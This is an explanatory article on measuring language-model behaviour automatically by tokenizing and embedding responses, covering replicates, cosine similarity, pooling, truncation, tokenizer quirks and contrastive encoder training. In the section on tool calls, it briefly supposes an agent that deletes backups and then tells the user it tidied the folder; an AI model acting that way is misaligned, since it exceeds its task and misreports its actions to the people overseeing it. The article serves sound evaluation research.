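# Tokenizing and embedding language model responses to measure behaviour automatically

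## What it means to score behaviour from text

Language models answer most prompts in free text, so an evaluator who wants to know how often a model refuses, hedges or flatters may have to read many thousands of answers. Automatic scoring replaces most of that reading with computation. One common method uses a separate model, called an encoder, to turn each response from the model under study (the evaluated model) into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. The evaluator then computes a score from the vectors.

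Suppose someone who has lost a key asks how to get into their own house. One response is "You can pick the lock on your front door with two hairpins." A second gives the same advice in other words: "Bend a pair of bobby pins and work the cylinder open." A third is a refusal: "I can't help you pick the lock on your front door." Grouping by wording would put the refusal with the first response, since eight of its eleven words also occur there, whereas the second response shares only the word "the" with the first. Grouping by behaviour would put the two helpful responses together, and grouping by topic could put all three together. The evaluator therefore has to decide which difference counts and then check that the score follows it.

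### Behaviour as a distribution of responses

A single response is weak evidence of what a model does with a prompt, because the same prompt can yield a different response on the next run. The model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model handles as one unit) and normally draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) writes the output distribution for a prompt x as p_x(y) = P(Y_x = y), the probability that the model returns the text y. One response is one draw from this distribution. Several draws from the same model on the same prompt, called replicates, let an evaluator estimate the distribution.

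A single sampled response can be a misleading measure of whether a model refuses a request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models, sampling each prompt 20 times per model with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three compliances. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single response matched the label based on many samples 92.5 percent of the time.

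Some of that instability came from the labelling. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32 percent of prompts changed label with one labelling model and 27.3 percent with another. All four evaluated models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), so the rates may not hold for the largest systems, but the case for replicates does not depend on the exact rates.

### Sorting responses by hand

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) base their method on this idea in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They fix the prompt, model and sampling settings, run the prompt N times with no memory between runs, and reduce each response to a canonical outcome, which is the answer it gives regardless of wording. If outcome i occurs n_i times, its estimated probability is n_i/N. They asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite for the best music album ever 50 times at temperature 0.8. The estimated probabilities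 were 0.90 for *The Dark Side of the Moon* and 0.10 for *Abbey Road*.

Two such distributions can be compared by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. When the user was American, the same two albums had probabilities 0.36 and 0.64, so the distance between the two distributions is ½(0.54 + 0.54) = 0.54.

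The arithmetic is trivial once each response has been assigned an outcome, but assigning the outcomes is laborious. When the prompt asked for an answer in 20 words, the 50 responses at temperature 0.8 had 23 different wordings but all named the same album. In another condition, all 50 responses were worded differently but named only five albums between them. If every wording counted as a separate behaviour, that condition's entropy (a measure of spread, in bits) would be log₂ 50, or about 5.64. When each response was mapped to the album it named, the entropy was 0.996, roughly that of a coin toss.

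Garcia-Lorite and Merino did this mapping manually, and it took judgement. One response put two albums in first place, and they assigned it to *Abbey Road* because the explanation that followed called that album the best. The choice mattered more in a task where the model had to classify a borrower's risk. The borrower paid €24,000 a year on an income of €60,000, a ratio of 40 percent, which was medium risk under the rules in the prompt. Under one phrasing of the question, some responses opened with "High risk", worked through the figures and ended by correcting themselves to medium. An evaluator who scores the opening verdict records errors, while one who scores the whole response finds that phrasing 100 percent correct. Garcia-Lorite and Merino therefore treat the mapping as part of the measurement and think it needs its own validation. An automatic scorer makes the same kind of choice,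 but the choice is harder to see.

### From response to score

The borrower experiment produced 1,500 responses (five phrasings, three temperatures, 100 runs each), which people can still sort. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, put 10,000 prompts to each of 32 models, which makes 320,000 responses. They embedded the responses instead. Their pipeline has every link of the chain:

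| Link | What it is | In Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The text that the evaluated model returns to a prompt | One per prompt and model |
| Tokens | The units into which the encoder's tokenizer splits the response | At most 1,024 per response |
| Token vectors | One list of numbers per token, which the encoder computes from the token and its context | 4,096 numbers each |
| Response vector | One list of numbers for the whole response, which a pooling rule makes from the token vectors | The average of the token vectors |
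| Score | A number computed from response vectors | The distance between two models' vectors for the same prompt, averaged over all prompts |

The tokens used for scoring are the encoder's, and how the evaluated model tokenized its text while writing does not affect the score. The individual numbers in a response vector have no agreed meaning, so the vector is not a score by itself. It becomes informative when it is compared with something else, such as a reference answer, another replicate or another model's response, or when it is given to a classifier trained on examples.

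The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take an imaginary encoder that assigns only two numbers to each token, and a response of two tokens with vectors (2, 6) and (4, 2). Averaging them gives the response vector (3, 4). Let another response have the vector (4, 3). The products sum to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A response at (4, −3) would be perpendicular to the one at (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.

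The cosine of two vectors depends on their directions, not their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is exactly 1. Qiao and colleagues used straight-line distance, which is 5 for these two vectors.

Encoders rarely give unrelated texts a cosine of 0. In *SemScore* (2024), a tutorial published on Hugging Face, an encoder gives "lemon" and "orange" a cosine of 0.534 and "lemon" and "money" a cosine of 0.228. To interpret a cosine, an evaluator therefore needs to know what unrelated texts score with the same encoder.

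### Two responses with one vector

If the encoder gives two responses the same vector, no later step can distinguish them. Every later step, whether it computes cosine similarity, clusters the responses or applies a trained classifier, receives only the vector and not the text. Formally, if r(y) is the vector for response y and r(y) = r(y′), then g(r(y)) = g(r(y′)) for any function g.

Such collisions can arise at any link. In the toy example, tokens at (1, 3) and (5, 5) also average to (3, 4), so pooling merges two responses whose token vectors differ. Truncation can also merge responses. If the software drops everything after 1,024 tokens, two responses that differ only after that point become identical, and a correction at the end of a long answer, like the one in the borrower task, is lost. The median response in Qiao and colleagues' data was 74 tokens long, so the limit would matter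 little for most of their responses, but it would matter more for long reports or reasoning traces.

The same limit appears in the mathematics of both embedding papers. Qiao and colleagues call their distance a pseudometric because two different models can be at distance zero if their encoded responses coincide on every prompt. The statistical test of Rauba and colleagues detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores, so the full distributions of text may still differ when the result is negative.

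Losing information can be useful. Garcia-Lorite and Merino deliberately discarded 22 of 23 wordings, and Rauba and colleagues also want "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" to count as one recommendation. The loss becomes a problem when the encoder drops, or nearly drops, the difference the evaluator set out to measure. Near-collisions are less serious than exact ones, because a classifier with enough examples may still find a small difference between vectors that barely changes their cosine. In the locked-out householder example, the score depends on whether the encoder places "I can't help you" far from the advice about hairpins, which the cosine formula doesn't guarantee.

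### Other ways to score free text

Word-overlap metrics count the words, or short runs of words, that a response shares with a reference answer. They need no encoder. On the lock example, they would pair the refusal with the hairpin answer.

Keyword rules search for fixed phrases. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on evaluating bias, counts a response as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it is shorter than 50 characters. That rule classifies all three lock answers correctly, but it would misclassify "Use two bent hairpins." as a refusal because it is so short.

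An entailment model classifies whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question and grouped those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

A judge is a language model with written instructions to label or grade responses. Judges produced Larsen's labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instructs its judge to score responses from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct or ethical. In human coding, people read and label the responses themselves. This is slow but remains the usual standard for checking the automatic methods.

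### From word overlap to embeddings

The overlap metrics came from machine translation. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the one that became most common in the field. It counts the word sequences that a translation shares with human reference translations and penalises very short output. ROUGE (2004) applied a similar approach to summaries, and METEOR (2005) also accepted matches between word stems and synonyms. These metrics still handled paraphrase poorly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars", and both BLEU and METEOR rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper's own metric replaces exact word matches with cosine similarities between token vectors from BERT, a neural network that gives a word different vectors in different contexts.

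BERTScore keeps a vector for every token. Later in 2019, in *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT to produce one useful vector per text. Speed was a large part of its appeal. BERT normally compared two sentences by processing them together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took 49,995,000 passes through the network, or about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once, which takes about 5 seconds for the whole set, and computing the cosine similarities takes another hundredth of a second.

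Reimers and Gurevych compared the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings with human ratings of similarity on seven datasets. Averaging BERT's token vectors without further training gave a mean rank correlation of 0.548, below the 0.613 of GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. The base version of Sentence-BERT, trained on sentence pairs labelled for entailment, reached 0.749. An evaluator who averages token vectors from any available model may therefore get worse results than a much simpler method would give.

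*SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), the paper behind the Hugging Face tutorial, applied the single-vector approach to responses from instruction-following language models, scoring each response by the cosine between its vector and that of a human-written reference. In one example, the response was "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues" and the reference was "Glad you made it safe and sound". A human rater gave the response the top grade, but ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, gave it 0.143 out of 1. Across 252 instructions and 12 models, the average cosine ranked the models much as human raters did (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.879), ahead of BERTScore at 0.848 and BLEU at 0.667. These correlations are based on twelve averages, and one person did most of the new rating, so they support using the cosine to rank models but are much weaker evidence of its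 accuracy on any single response. The method also requires a reference answer for every prompt. Rauba and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues later avoided this requirement by comparing responses with one another.

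## Preparing and tokenizing the responses

The evaluator first has to decide what text to give the encoder, because anything left in can affect the score. Besides the answer, a language model's saved output may include the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, reasoning that the model wrote before answering, calls to outside tools such as a search engine, formatting marks and stock disclaimers.

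### Which text to embed

Qiao and colleagues embedded only the responses, which is the simplest choice when every model answers the same prompts. Including the prompt would make the responses look more alike, because they would share a stretch of text. For example, suppose two responses have the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), and each follows the same prompt, which is three times as long as the response. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the prompt's token vectors always average (5, 0). The average over all tokens is then ¾(5, 0) + ¼(3, 4) = (4.5, 1) for the first text and (4.75, −0.75) for the second, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.93.

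Real encoders show a similar effect. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, embedded 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in a number, from 1 to 1,000. The cosines between neighbouring sentences clustered much more tightly near 1 than those between the bare numbers.

If the prompts differ, embedding them with the responses increases the distance between the vectors. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) gave models 15 rewordings of each request in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* and measured how far apart the embedded outputs were. Had the prompts been included, the differences in their wording would have added to that distance.

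Some responses are hard to interpret without the prompt. "Yes, that's fine" could be a reply to a question about a dinner menu or about a dangerous dose of a drug. Leaving out the prompt does no harm when the evaluator compares repeated responses to one prompt, but a classifier that labels responses to many prompts may need the prompt as well.

If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 100-token answer, the reasoning makes up 95 percent of the text and will dominate an average over the whole response. The reasoning may also contain plans that the model dropped, so one vector can combine a refusal with a draft of the forbidden answer. An evaluator who cares about both the reasoning and the answer can embed them separately and report two scores.

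Tool calls may contain the behaviour being measured. An agent (a model that acts through tools) might delete the backups and then tell the user "I've tidied the folder", which would look harmless on its own. But a raw call consists largely of field names and brackets that all calls share, so rules that check the call directly are often a better choice than an embedding. Earlier turns have the same drawback as the prompt, but some questions require them, such as whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

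### Removing formatting, disclaimers and names

Two models can give the same advice, one in bullet points and the other in prose. Stripping the formatting reduces that difference, which helps an evaluator measure advice but removes some of the evidence of style.

Researchers also have to decide whether to remove disclaimers. If a model ends every medical answer with the same line about seeing a doctor, that line makes the answers more alike, especially the short ones. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, appended one irrelevant sentence to texts of various lengths and found that it changed their score less in longer texts. In a study of hedging, however, the disclaimer is part of the behaviour being measured and has to stay. Any removal rule has to work equally well for every model,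 because a pattern that matches only one model's stock phrases will create a difference between models that wasn't there.

Names can make equivalent decisions look different. In one part of their wargame study, Shrivastava and colleagues used prompts about different international crises, so the responses named different countries. They masked the country names before scoring to compare only the recommended actions. After masking, "Impose sanctions on Russia" and "Impose sanctions on China" both become "Impose sanctions on [country]", so the score no longer reflects which country a model chose to sanction.

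A separate test replaced the country names in the prompts with colours. Changing the prompts may change how the evaluated model responds, whereas masking a finished response changes only the measurement. An evaluator should keep the original text either way, since a masking rule that looked sensible may turn out to have removed the behaviour being measured.

### How a tokenizer builds its pieces

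Once the text is ready, the encoder's tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often of 30,000 to 150,000 entries. Common words usually have their own entry, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into parts called subwords.

*Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ways to build such a vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a training text. Suppose the training text contains "lock" five times, "locked" four times, "picked" twice and "log" once. The letters c and k are adjacent in the first three words, so that pair occurs 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 times, more than any other.

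| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "locked" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | l, o, c, k, e, d |
| 1 | c + k | 11 | l, o, ck, e, d |
| 2 | l + o | 10 | lo, ck, e, d |
| 3 | lo + ck | 9 | lock, e, d |
| 4 | e + d | 6 | lock, ed |

If training stops here, the tokenizer splits any new word by applying these four merges in the same order. "Unlocked" becomes u, n, lock, ed. The training text never contained "un", so the prefix that reverses the meaning remains two separate letters. The misspelling "lokced" becomes lo, k, c, ed, which doesn't include the piece "lock".

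Real tokenizers make tens of thousands of merges. WordPiece, the version BERT uses, merges the pair that most increases the likelihood of the training text. The unigram method instead starts with a large vocabulary and trims it. All these methods rely on statistics, not rules of grammar, so the pieces may not match the meaningful parts of a word.

### The encoder's own tokenizer

The encoder's tokenizer and the evaluated model's tokenizer may split the same response differently. For the geological term "anticlinal", Truong and colleagues list four tokens from Llama 2 (ant, ic, l, inal) and three from BERT (anti, clin, al). So an evaluator can't use the token count from the evaluated model's provider to tell whether a response will fit within the encoder's input limit.

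The mismatch causes more trouble when a score combines numbers from both models. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) pairs an encoder's vectors with the probabilities that evaluated models assigned to the same text. It uses whole words, separated mostly by spaces, because the models' tokens were hard to align. For each word, it averages the encoder's token vectors and multiplies the evaluated model's token probabilities, so a word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.4.

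The encoder's tokenizer adds its own special tokens. BERT's adds one at the start of the text and one at the end. Some encoders also expect a written prefix. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) puts "query:" before each text for one family of encoders. These additions count toward the encoder's input limit.

Special tokens can distort a score if they also appear inside the response. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found 868 "sticky" tokens across 40 encoders. Repeating such a token in one of two sentences pulls their cosine similarity towards a fixed value, about 0.8 in one encoder, whatever the sentences mean. Many sticky tokens were special tokens, including BERT's start and end markers, but some were ordinary words or fragments. The experiments inserted each token many times, so one stray marker should matter less. Responses that repeat in a loop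 or are full of leftover chat-template markers are closer to the tested case, and an evaluator should flag them before embedding.

### Splits that can affect the vector

The splits in the table come from Truong and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and *Beyond Subtokens* (2026), except for the line of code. Its split follows from BERT's rule of separating every punctuation mark.

| Text | Tokenizer | Pieces |
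|---|---|---|
| quality | BERT | quality |
| qualification | BERT | qual, ifi, cation |
| anticlinal | BERT | anti, clin, al |
| anticlinal | RoBERTa and GPT-4 | antic, l, inal |
| 1,100 | Typical split at the comma | 1 · , · 100 |
| range(10): | BERT | range · ( · 10 · ) · : |

"Quality" and "qualification" share no tokens, so the encoder has to learn from context that they are related. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer also splits "strawberry" differently depending on capital letters, a leading space and surrounding symbols. With a tokenizer like that, removing the asterisks around a bold word can change the tokens of the word itself.

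Truong and colleagues checked whether tokenizers keep negative prefixes and suffixes as separate pieces, using about 2,000 words such as "unintended". The best tokenizer did so for roughly 75 percent of them. When a tokenizer fails, "illogical", for instance, may begin with the piece "ill". Small language models that the team trained to tell negated from non-negated words still did so with over 93 percent accuracy. For larger models, the team found no significant correlation between a correct split and a correct answer. The tests used language models, not encoders that compress a text into one vector, but they suggest that an incorrect split doesn't always cause an error in the score.

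Encoders often fail to distinguish between texts that differ only in a number. Deng and colleagues tested whether 13 encoders could match a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the correct one of two answers that differed only in the number. Average accuracy was 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the encoder that Qiao and colleagues used, scored 62.5 percent on single-digit numbers but only 52.3 percent on four-digit ones, which tokenizers are more likely to split. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because writing the numbers out as words helped most encoders only slightly. An evaluator who needs to know whether a response recommends 50 milligrams or 500 should extract the number with a rule.

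**Misspellings.** One wrong letter can make a tokenizer split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a test of two French versions of BERT on misspelt words. The average cosine between a misspelt word and its correct form was 0.19 in legal texts, 0.39 in medical texts and 0.27 in emails. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to misspellings than those that use smaller pieces, though it tested language models rather than embedding models. A single typo in a long response should have little effect on an average. Misspellings matter more in very short answers, or when a model imitates a user's spelling.

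BERT's tokenizer also discards line breaks and indentation, and in Python indentation can change what a program does. For example, a script might contain the lines `if confirmed:`, `backup()` and `delete_files()`. If both commands are indented under the condition, the script deletes files only after confirmation, but if only `backup()` is indented, it deletes them regardless. Both versions produce the same tokens and therefore the same vector. To measure what code does, an evaluator should run it or analyse it with a parser.

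**Text in other languages.** Tokenizers trained mostly on English split many other languages into more pieces. BERT's English tokenizer separates Chinese text into single characters and replaces any character missing from its vocabulary with one "unknown" token, so different characters can end up as the same token. Multilingual tokenizers also split text unevenly. In Michail and colleagues' data, the same set of texts had a median length of 58 tokens in one written variety of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, and 65 in another.

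Michail and colleagues tested whether an encoder places a sentence in another language closer to its English original than to an English version with one altered meaning. Accuracy was lower for languages with more tokens per text, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.79 on three datasets. It was also lower for languages with less training data, which are often the ones split into more tokens, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of splitting. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which small encoders built for Amharic outperformed a much larger multilingual one that split the text into more tokens. If a study compares a model's behaviour across languages, a lower score in one of them may come from the encoder rather than the model's behaviour.

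### When the response is too long

Software commonly truncates an over-long response and continues running. The limit may be a setting that is lower than the encoder's maximum. For example, Qiao and colleagues lowered their limit from 1,024 tokens to 256 for a separate analysis of token vectors.

Suppose a tenant asks whether to withhold rent over a broken boiler, and the model writes a 1,800-token response. The first 1,700 tokens explain how to withhold the rent. The final 100-token paragraph withdraws that advice because the tenant could face eviction. The encoder accepts 1,024 tokens, including two that it adds, which leaves room for 1,022 tokens of the response.

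Cutting the text at the limit drops 778 tokens, or 43 percent of the answer. This removes the whole passage that withdraws the advice to withhold rent, so the answer is scored as if it still gave that advice. Keeping the last 1,022 tokens instead would keep the withdrawal but lose the opening. That may suit a study of final verdicts, but it would fail on answers that give their verdict first.

The evaluator can instead split the answer into chunks and embed each one. With nine chunks of 200 tokens, the withdrawal fills half of the last chunk, where a classifier has a good chance of finding it. Averaging the nine vectors would undo most of this advantage, because the withdrawal would again have a weight of only 1/18. Scoring the chunks separately and then applying a rule usually works better, such as counting the advice as withdrawn if the classifier finds a withdrawal in any chunk.

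Chunking can also cause errors. "Do not do this" is hard to interpret if "this" refers to something in the previous chunk, so chunks should follow paragraph breaks where possible and overlap by a sentence or two. Long answers also have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of chunks, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent, of nine-chunk answers, compared with 2 percent of answers that fit in one chunk.

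A longer-context encoder can process all 1,800 tokens together, so it can use the advice when it encodes the withdrawal. But the withdrawal is only 5.6 percent of the text, and many encoders give extra weight to the beginning. Michail and colleagues altered one sentence per text and found that encoders detected the change less reliably in longer texts. In one dataset, average accuracy was 15.4 percent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. The evaluator can check for this problem by embedding the answer with and without its last paragraph. If the score barely changes, the longer limit hasn't solved it. An evaluator who switches encoders has to re-embed the short responses too, because cosines from different encoders aren't on the same scale.

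Scoring chunks separately is the safest of these options for behaviour that may appear in only one paragraph, such as a withdrawal or a late refusal. A single vector from a longer-context encoder works better for properties that run through the whole response, such as its topic or tone.

### Checks before embedding

The evaluator should count tokens with the encoder's tokenizer, including special tokens and any prefix, and report the share of responses over the limit for each model. An overall share can hide a high rate of truncation in a few models. In a sample of 2,400 responses, Qiao and colleagues found that 4.5 percent (108 responses) were longer than 512 tokens, the limit of two encoders they used as a check. If the 32 models had contributed equally and all the long responses had come from two of them, the encoders would have truncated 72 percent of those two models' responses.

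Empty responses should be counted as a separate outcome and left out of the similarity scores. They can result from a failed request, a content filter, or a model that used up its token allowance on reasoning. The encoder still returns a vector for an empty text, because the special tokens remain, and that vector is the same every time. If 10 of 20 replicates are empty, 45 of the 190 pairs have a cosine of exactly 1, and a model that often failed to answer will look consistent.

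Finally, the evaluator should compare response lengths across models, including the longest responses as well as the median. If one model typically writes 60 tokens and another 600, a difference in their scores may be partly due to length. Comparing scores only among responses of similar length shows how much of the difference remains.

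## Turning tokens into one vector

After splitting a response into tokens, the encoder looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. At this point "lock" has the same vector in a text about doors as in one about hair. The encoder then changes each vector in a series of layers, using the surrounding tokens. Nearly all current encoders are transformers, a type of neural network that does this with an operation called attention.

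In each layer, the encoder multiplies every token's current vector by learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weight of token j for token i is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over all the tokens. The weights for token i add up to 1. The layer uses them to average the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j, adds the result to the token's old vector, and passes the sum through a small network that processes each token separately. The next layer repeats the procedure.

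A toy version needs only the averaging. Suppose "lock" starts at (2, 2), "pick" at (4, 0) and "hair" at (0, 4), and the new vector for "lock" is an equally weighted average of its own vector and the other word's. Next to "pick" it becomes (3, 1), and next to "hair" it becomes (1, 3). The cosine between the two "lock" vectors was 1 in the table and is now 0.6.

In BERT, each token's vector depends on the tokens on both sides of it. Encoders built from text-generating models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, usually keep those models' restriction that a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Under this restriction, the vector for "lock" in "I can't help you pick the lock" can reflect the refusal, but the vector for "can't" is computed without the word "lock".

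### Pooling the token vectors

Mean pooling, used in the earlier examples, averages the token vectors. First-token pooling keeps only the vector of the special token at the start, and last-token pooling keeps only that of the final token. The single vector still carries information from the rest of the text, because attention has already mixed the other tokens into it. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) therefore treats every pooling rule as a weighted average. Mean pooling gives each token the same weight, while the other two rules use attention weights that the encoder learned in training. Last-token pooling suits encoders in which tokens draw only on earlier ones, because only the final token can then draw on the whole text.

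The evaluator should use the pooling rule that the encoder was trained with. Software will usually apply other rules without raising an error, but the encoder wasn't trained to make the resulting vectors comparable. Qwen3-Embedding was trained with last-token pooling, whereas Qiao and colleagues averaged its token vectors, so the encoder's benchmark scores may not apply to the vectors in their study.

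Averaging keeps the centre of the token vectors and discards their spread. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often that matters. They scored each pair of texts as (1 − d_μ)d_Σ, where d_μ is the distance between the two averages and d_Σ the distance between the two spreads, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is high when two texts have similar averages but different spreads. Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean score was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT further on pairs of texts. The further training had pulled the token vectors within each text closer together, so averaging discarded less spread. For one of the eight trained encoders, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, the score instead rose with further training, from 0.242 to 0.313.

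This result supports mean pooling but provides little evidence about behaviour. The pairs were random, so their members were mostly unrelated, while a refusal and an acceptance of the same request have similar averages. The score is also 0 whenever the two spreads are identical, even if the averages are identical too, so an encoder whose layers had already lost the difference between two responses would get a perfect score.

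### What contrastive training rewards

The further training that turns a language model into an encoder is usually contrastive. Developers collect pairs of texts that should have similar vectors, called positives, and set them against texts that should not, called negatives. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, give the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

L = −(1/n) Σ_i log [ exp(cos(s_i, s_i⁺)) / (exp(cos(s_i, s_i⁺)) + Σ_j exp(cos(s_i, s_ij⁻))) ].

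Here s_i is a text, s_i⁺ is its positive, s_ij⁻ are its negatives, and cos is the cosine between the encoder's vectors for two texts. Many developers also divide each cosine by a small constant, called the temperature, which enlarges the differences between them.

If a text's positive has a cosine of 0.8 and its two negatives have cosines of 0.5 and 0.1, the exponentials are 2.226, 1.649 and 1.105, so the loss is −log(2.226/4.979), or about 0.81. Lowering the first negative's cosine from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.72. Raising the positive's cosine would also reduce it. The encoder learns which texts count as similar from the pairs the developers chose, because nothing else in the formula defines similarity.

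Coelho and colleagues first used two random spans from the same web page as a positive pair and spans from other pages as negatives. Two spans from a page about locks usually share a subject, but one may explain how to pick a lock and the other warn against it. Placing them close together still lowers the loss. In a second stage, they used search queries paired with relevant documents. The negatives in this stage would also rarely include a refusal to answer the query, so the training puts little pressure on the encoder to separate refusals from answers.

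In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of negatives matters. They gave Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with an instruction to find the paragraph that answers each one. The model ranked the right paragraph first for 72.4 percent of questions. When they added a paraphrase of every question to the pool of candidates, accuracy fell to 1.4 percent, because the model typically returned the paraphrase instead of the answer. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered accuracy only to 68.5 percent, so the larger pool explains little of the drop.

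They then retrained the encoder, using the paraphrase as a negative in half of the examples. Accuracy rose to 47.0 percent with paraphrases in the pool and barely changed on the ordinary test, at 70.6 percent. Retraining on the same data without those negatives did not produce a similar gain. This suggests that an encoder can learn to separate responses on one subject by behaviour if it is trained on pairs that differ in that behaviour. It also suggests that a general-purpose encoder may never have been trained on such pairs.

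### Asking for one aspect of a text

Some encoders accept a prefix that specifies what kind of similarity to use. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) distinguishes encoders with a few fixed prefixes, such as "query:" and "passage:", from those that take an instruction in ordinary language. An evaluator could instruct the second kind to base similarity on whether responses refuse, in the hope that topic will not affect it.

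Whether an encoder follows an instruction depends largely on its training. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes three widely used general encoders as having no instruction-following ability, so they process an instruction as more text. Luo and Chatziafratis used customer messages labelled by emotion and intent. The encoder had to place each message closer to one with the same emotion or to one with the same intent, depending on the question. On their scale, an encoder that ignores the question scores 100 and one that always follows it scores 200. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which its developers trained with instructions, scored 190.

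When every pair of sentences came with its own instruction, the same encoder's similarity scores had a rank correlation of −0.017 with the correct ones, no better than ignoring the instructions. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that training with one instruction per task teaches an encoder to shift all the vectors for that task together, without picking out the words that matter in each text. An instruction about refusals or flattery could easily fail in the same way.

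Irrelevant instructions can also work well. Myntti and colleagues tried about 50 instructions on eight encoders, including a string of random keystrokes. On a test of science questions, the keystrokes were among the best instructions for Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest encoders in the comparison. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) likewise found no consistent link between a prompt's relevance and the quality of the embeddings. Results were better for finding translations. Even when the pool included an English paraphrase of each sentence, two of the eight encoders found the right translation about 95 percent of the time with their best instruction and language, while Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B did so only 50 percent of the time.

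An evaluator can run a similar check by embedding a few hundred labelled responses with the intended instruction, with no instruction, and with random keystrokes in its place. If the scores separate the behaviours equally well in all three conditions, the instruction isn't helping. Search systems normally add the instruction only to the query, but when an evaluator compares two responses, both play the same role, so both should have the same instruction.

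Cosine similarity may not reflect an aspect of the text that the vectors do contain. Luo and Chatziafratis embedded news articles and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the country where the news happened. The probe was right 94 to 96 percent of the time, so the vectors contained the location, but they did not cluster well by country because other content dominated the distances between them. The researchers then changed the pooling weights to favour the words that a chat model attends to when asked about location. Agreement between the clusters and the countries rose by 15 to 27 points out of 100, while the probe's accuracy changed by less than one point.

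### One sentence in ten

Simple arithmetic shows how a long response can hide a decisive sentence. Suppose a tenant asks about withholding rent and the model writes ten sentences of equal length. The first nine give background, and each has the same unit vector a. The tenth recommends withholding the rent and has the unit vector b, perpendicular to a. A second response has the same first nine sentences, but its tenth recommends against withholding the rent and, in this idealized case, has the vector −b.

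The pooled vectors point along 9a + b and 9a − b. Their dot product is 81 − 1 = 80, and each has a squared length of 81 + 1 = 82, so

cos = 80/82 ≈ 0.976.

The tenth sentence has turned around completely, yet the two responses look almost identical. With n sentences the cosine is ((n − 1)² − 1) / ((n − 1)² + 1), which rises quickly:

| Sentences in the response | Cosine after reversing one |
|---|---|
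| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.882 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 20 | 0.994 |
| 50 | 0.999 |

An evaluator who counts any cosine above 0.95 as agreement would record that the two ten-sentence responses gave the same advice.

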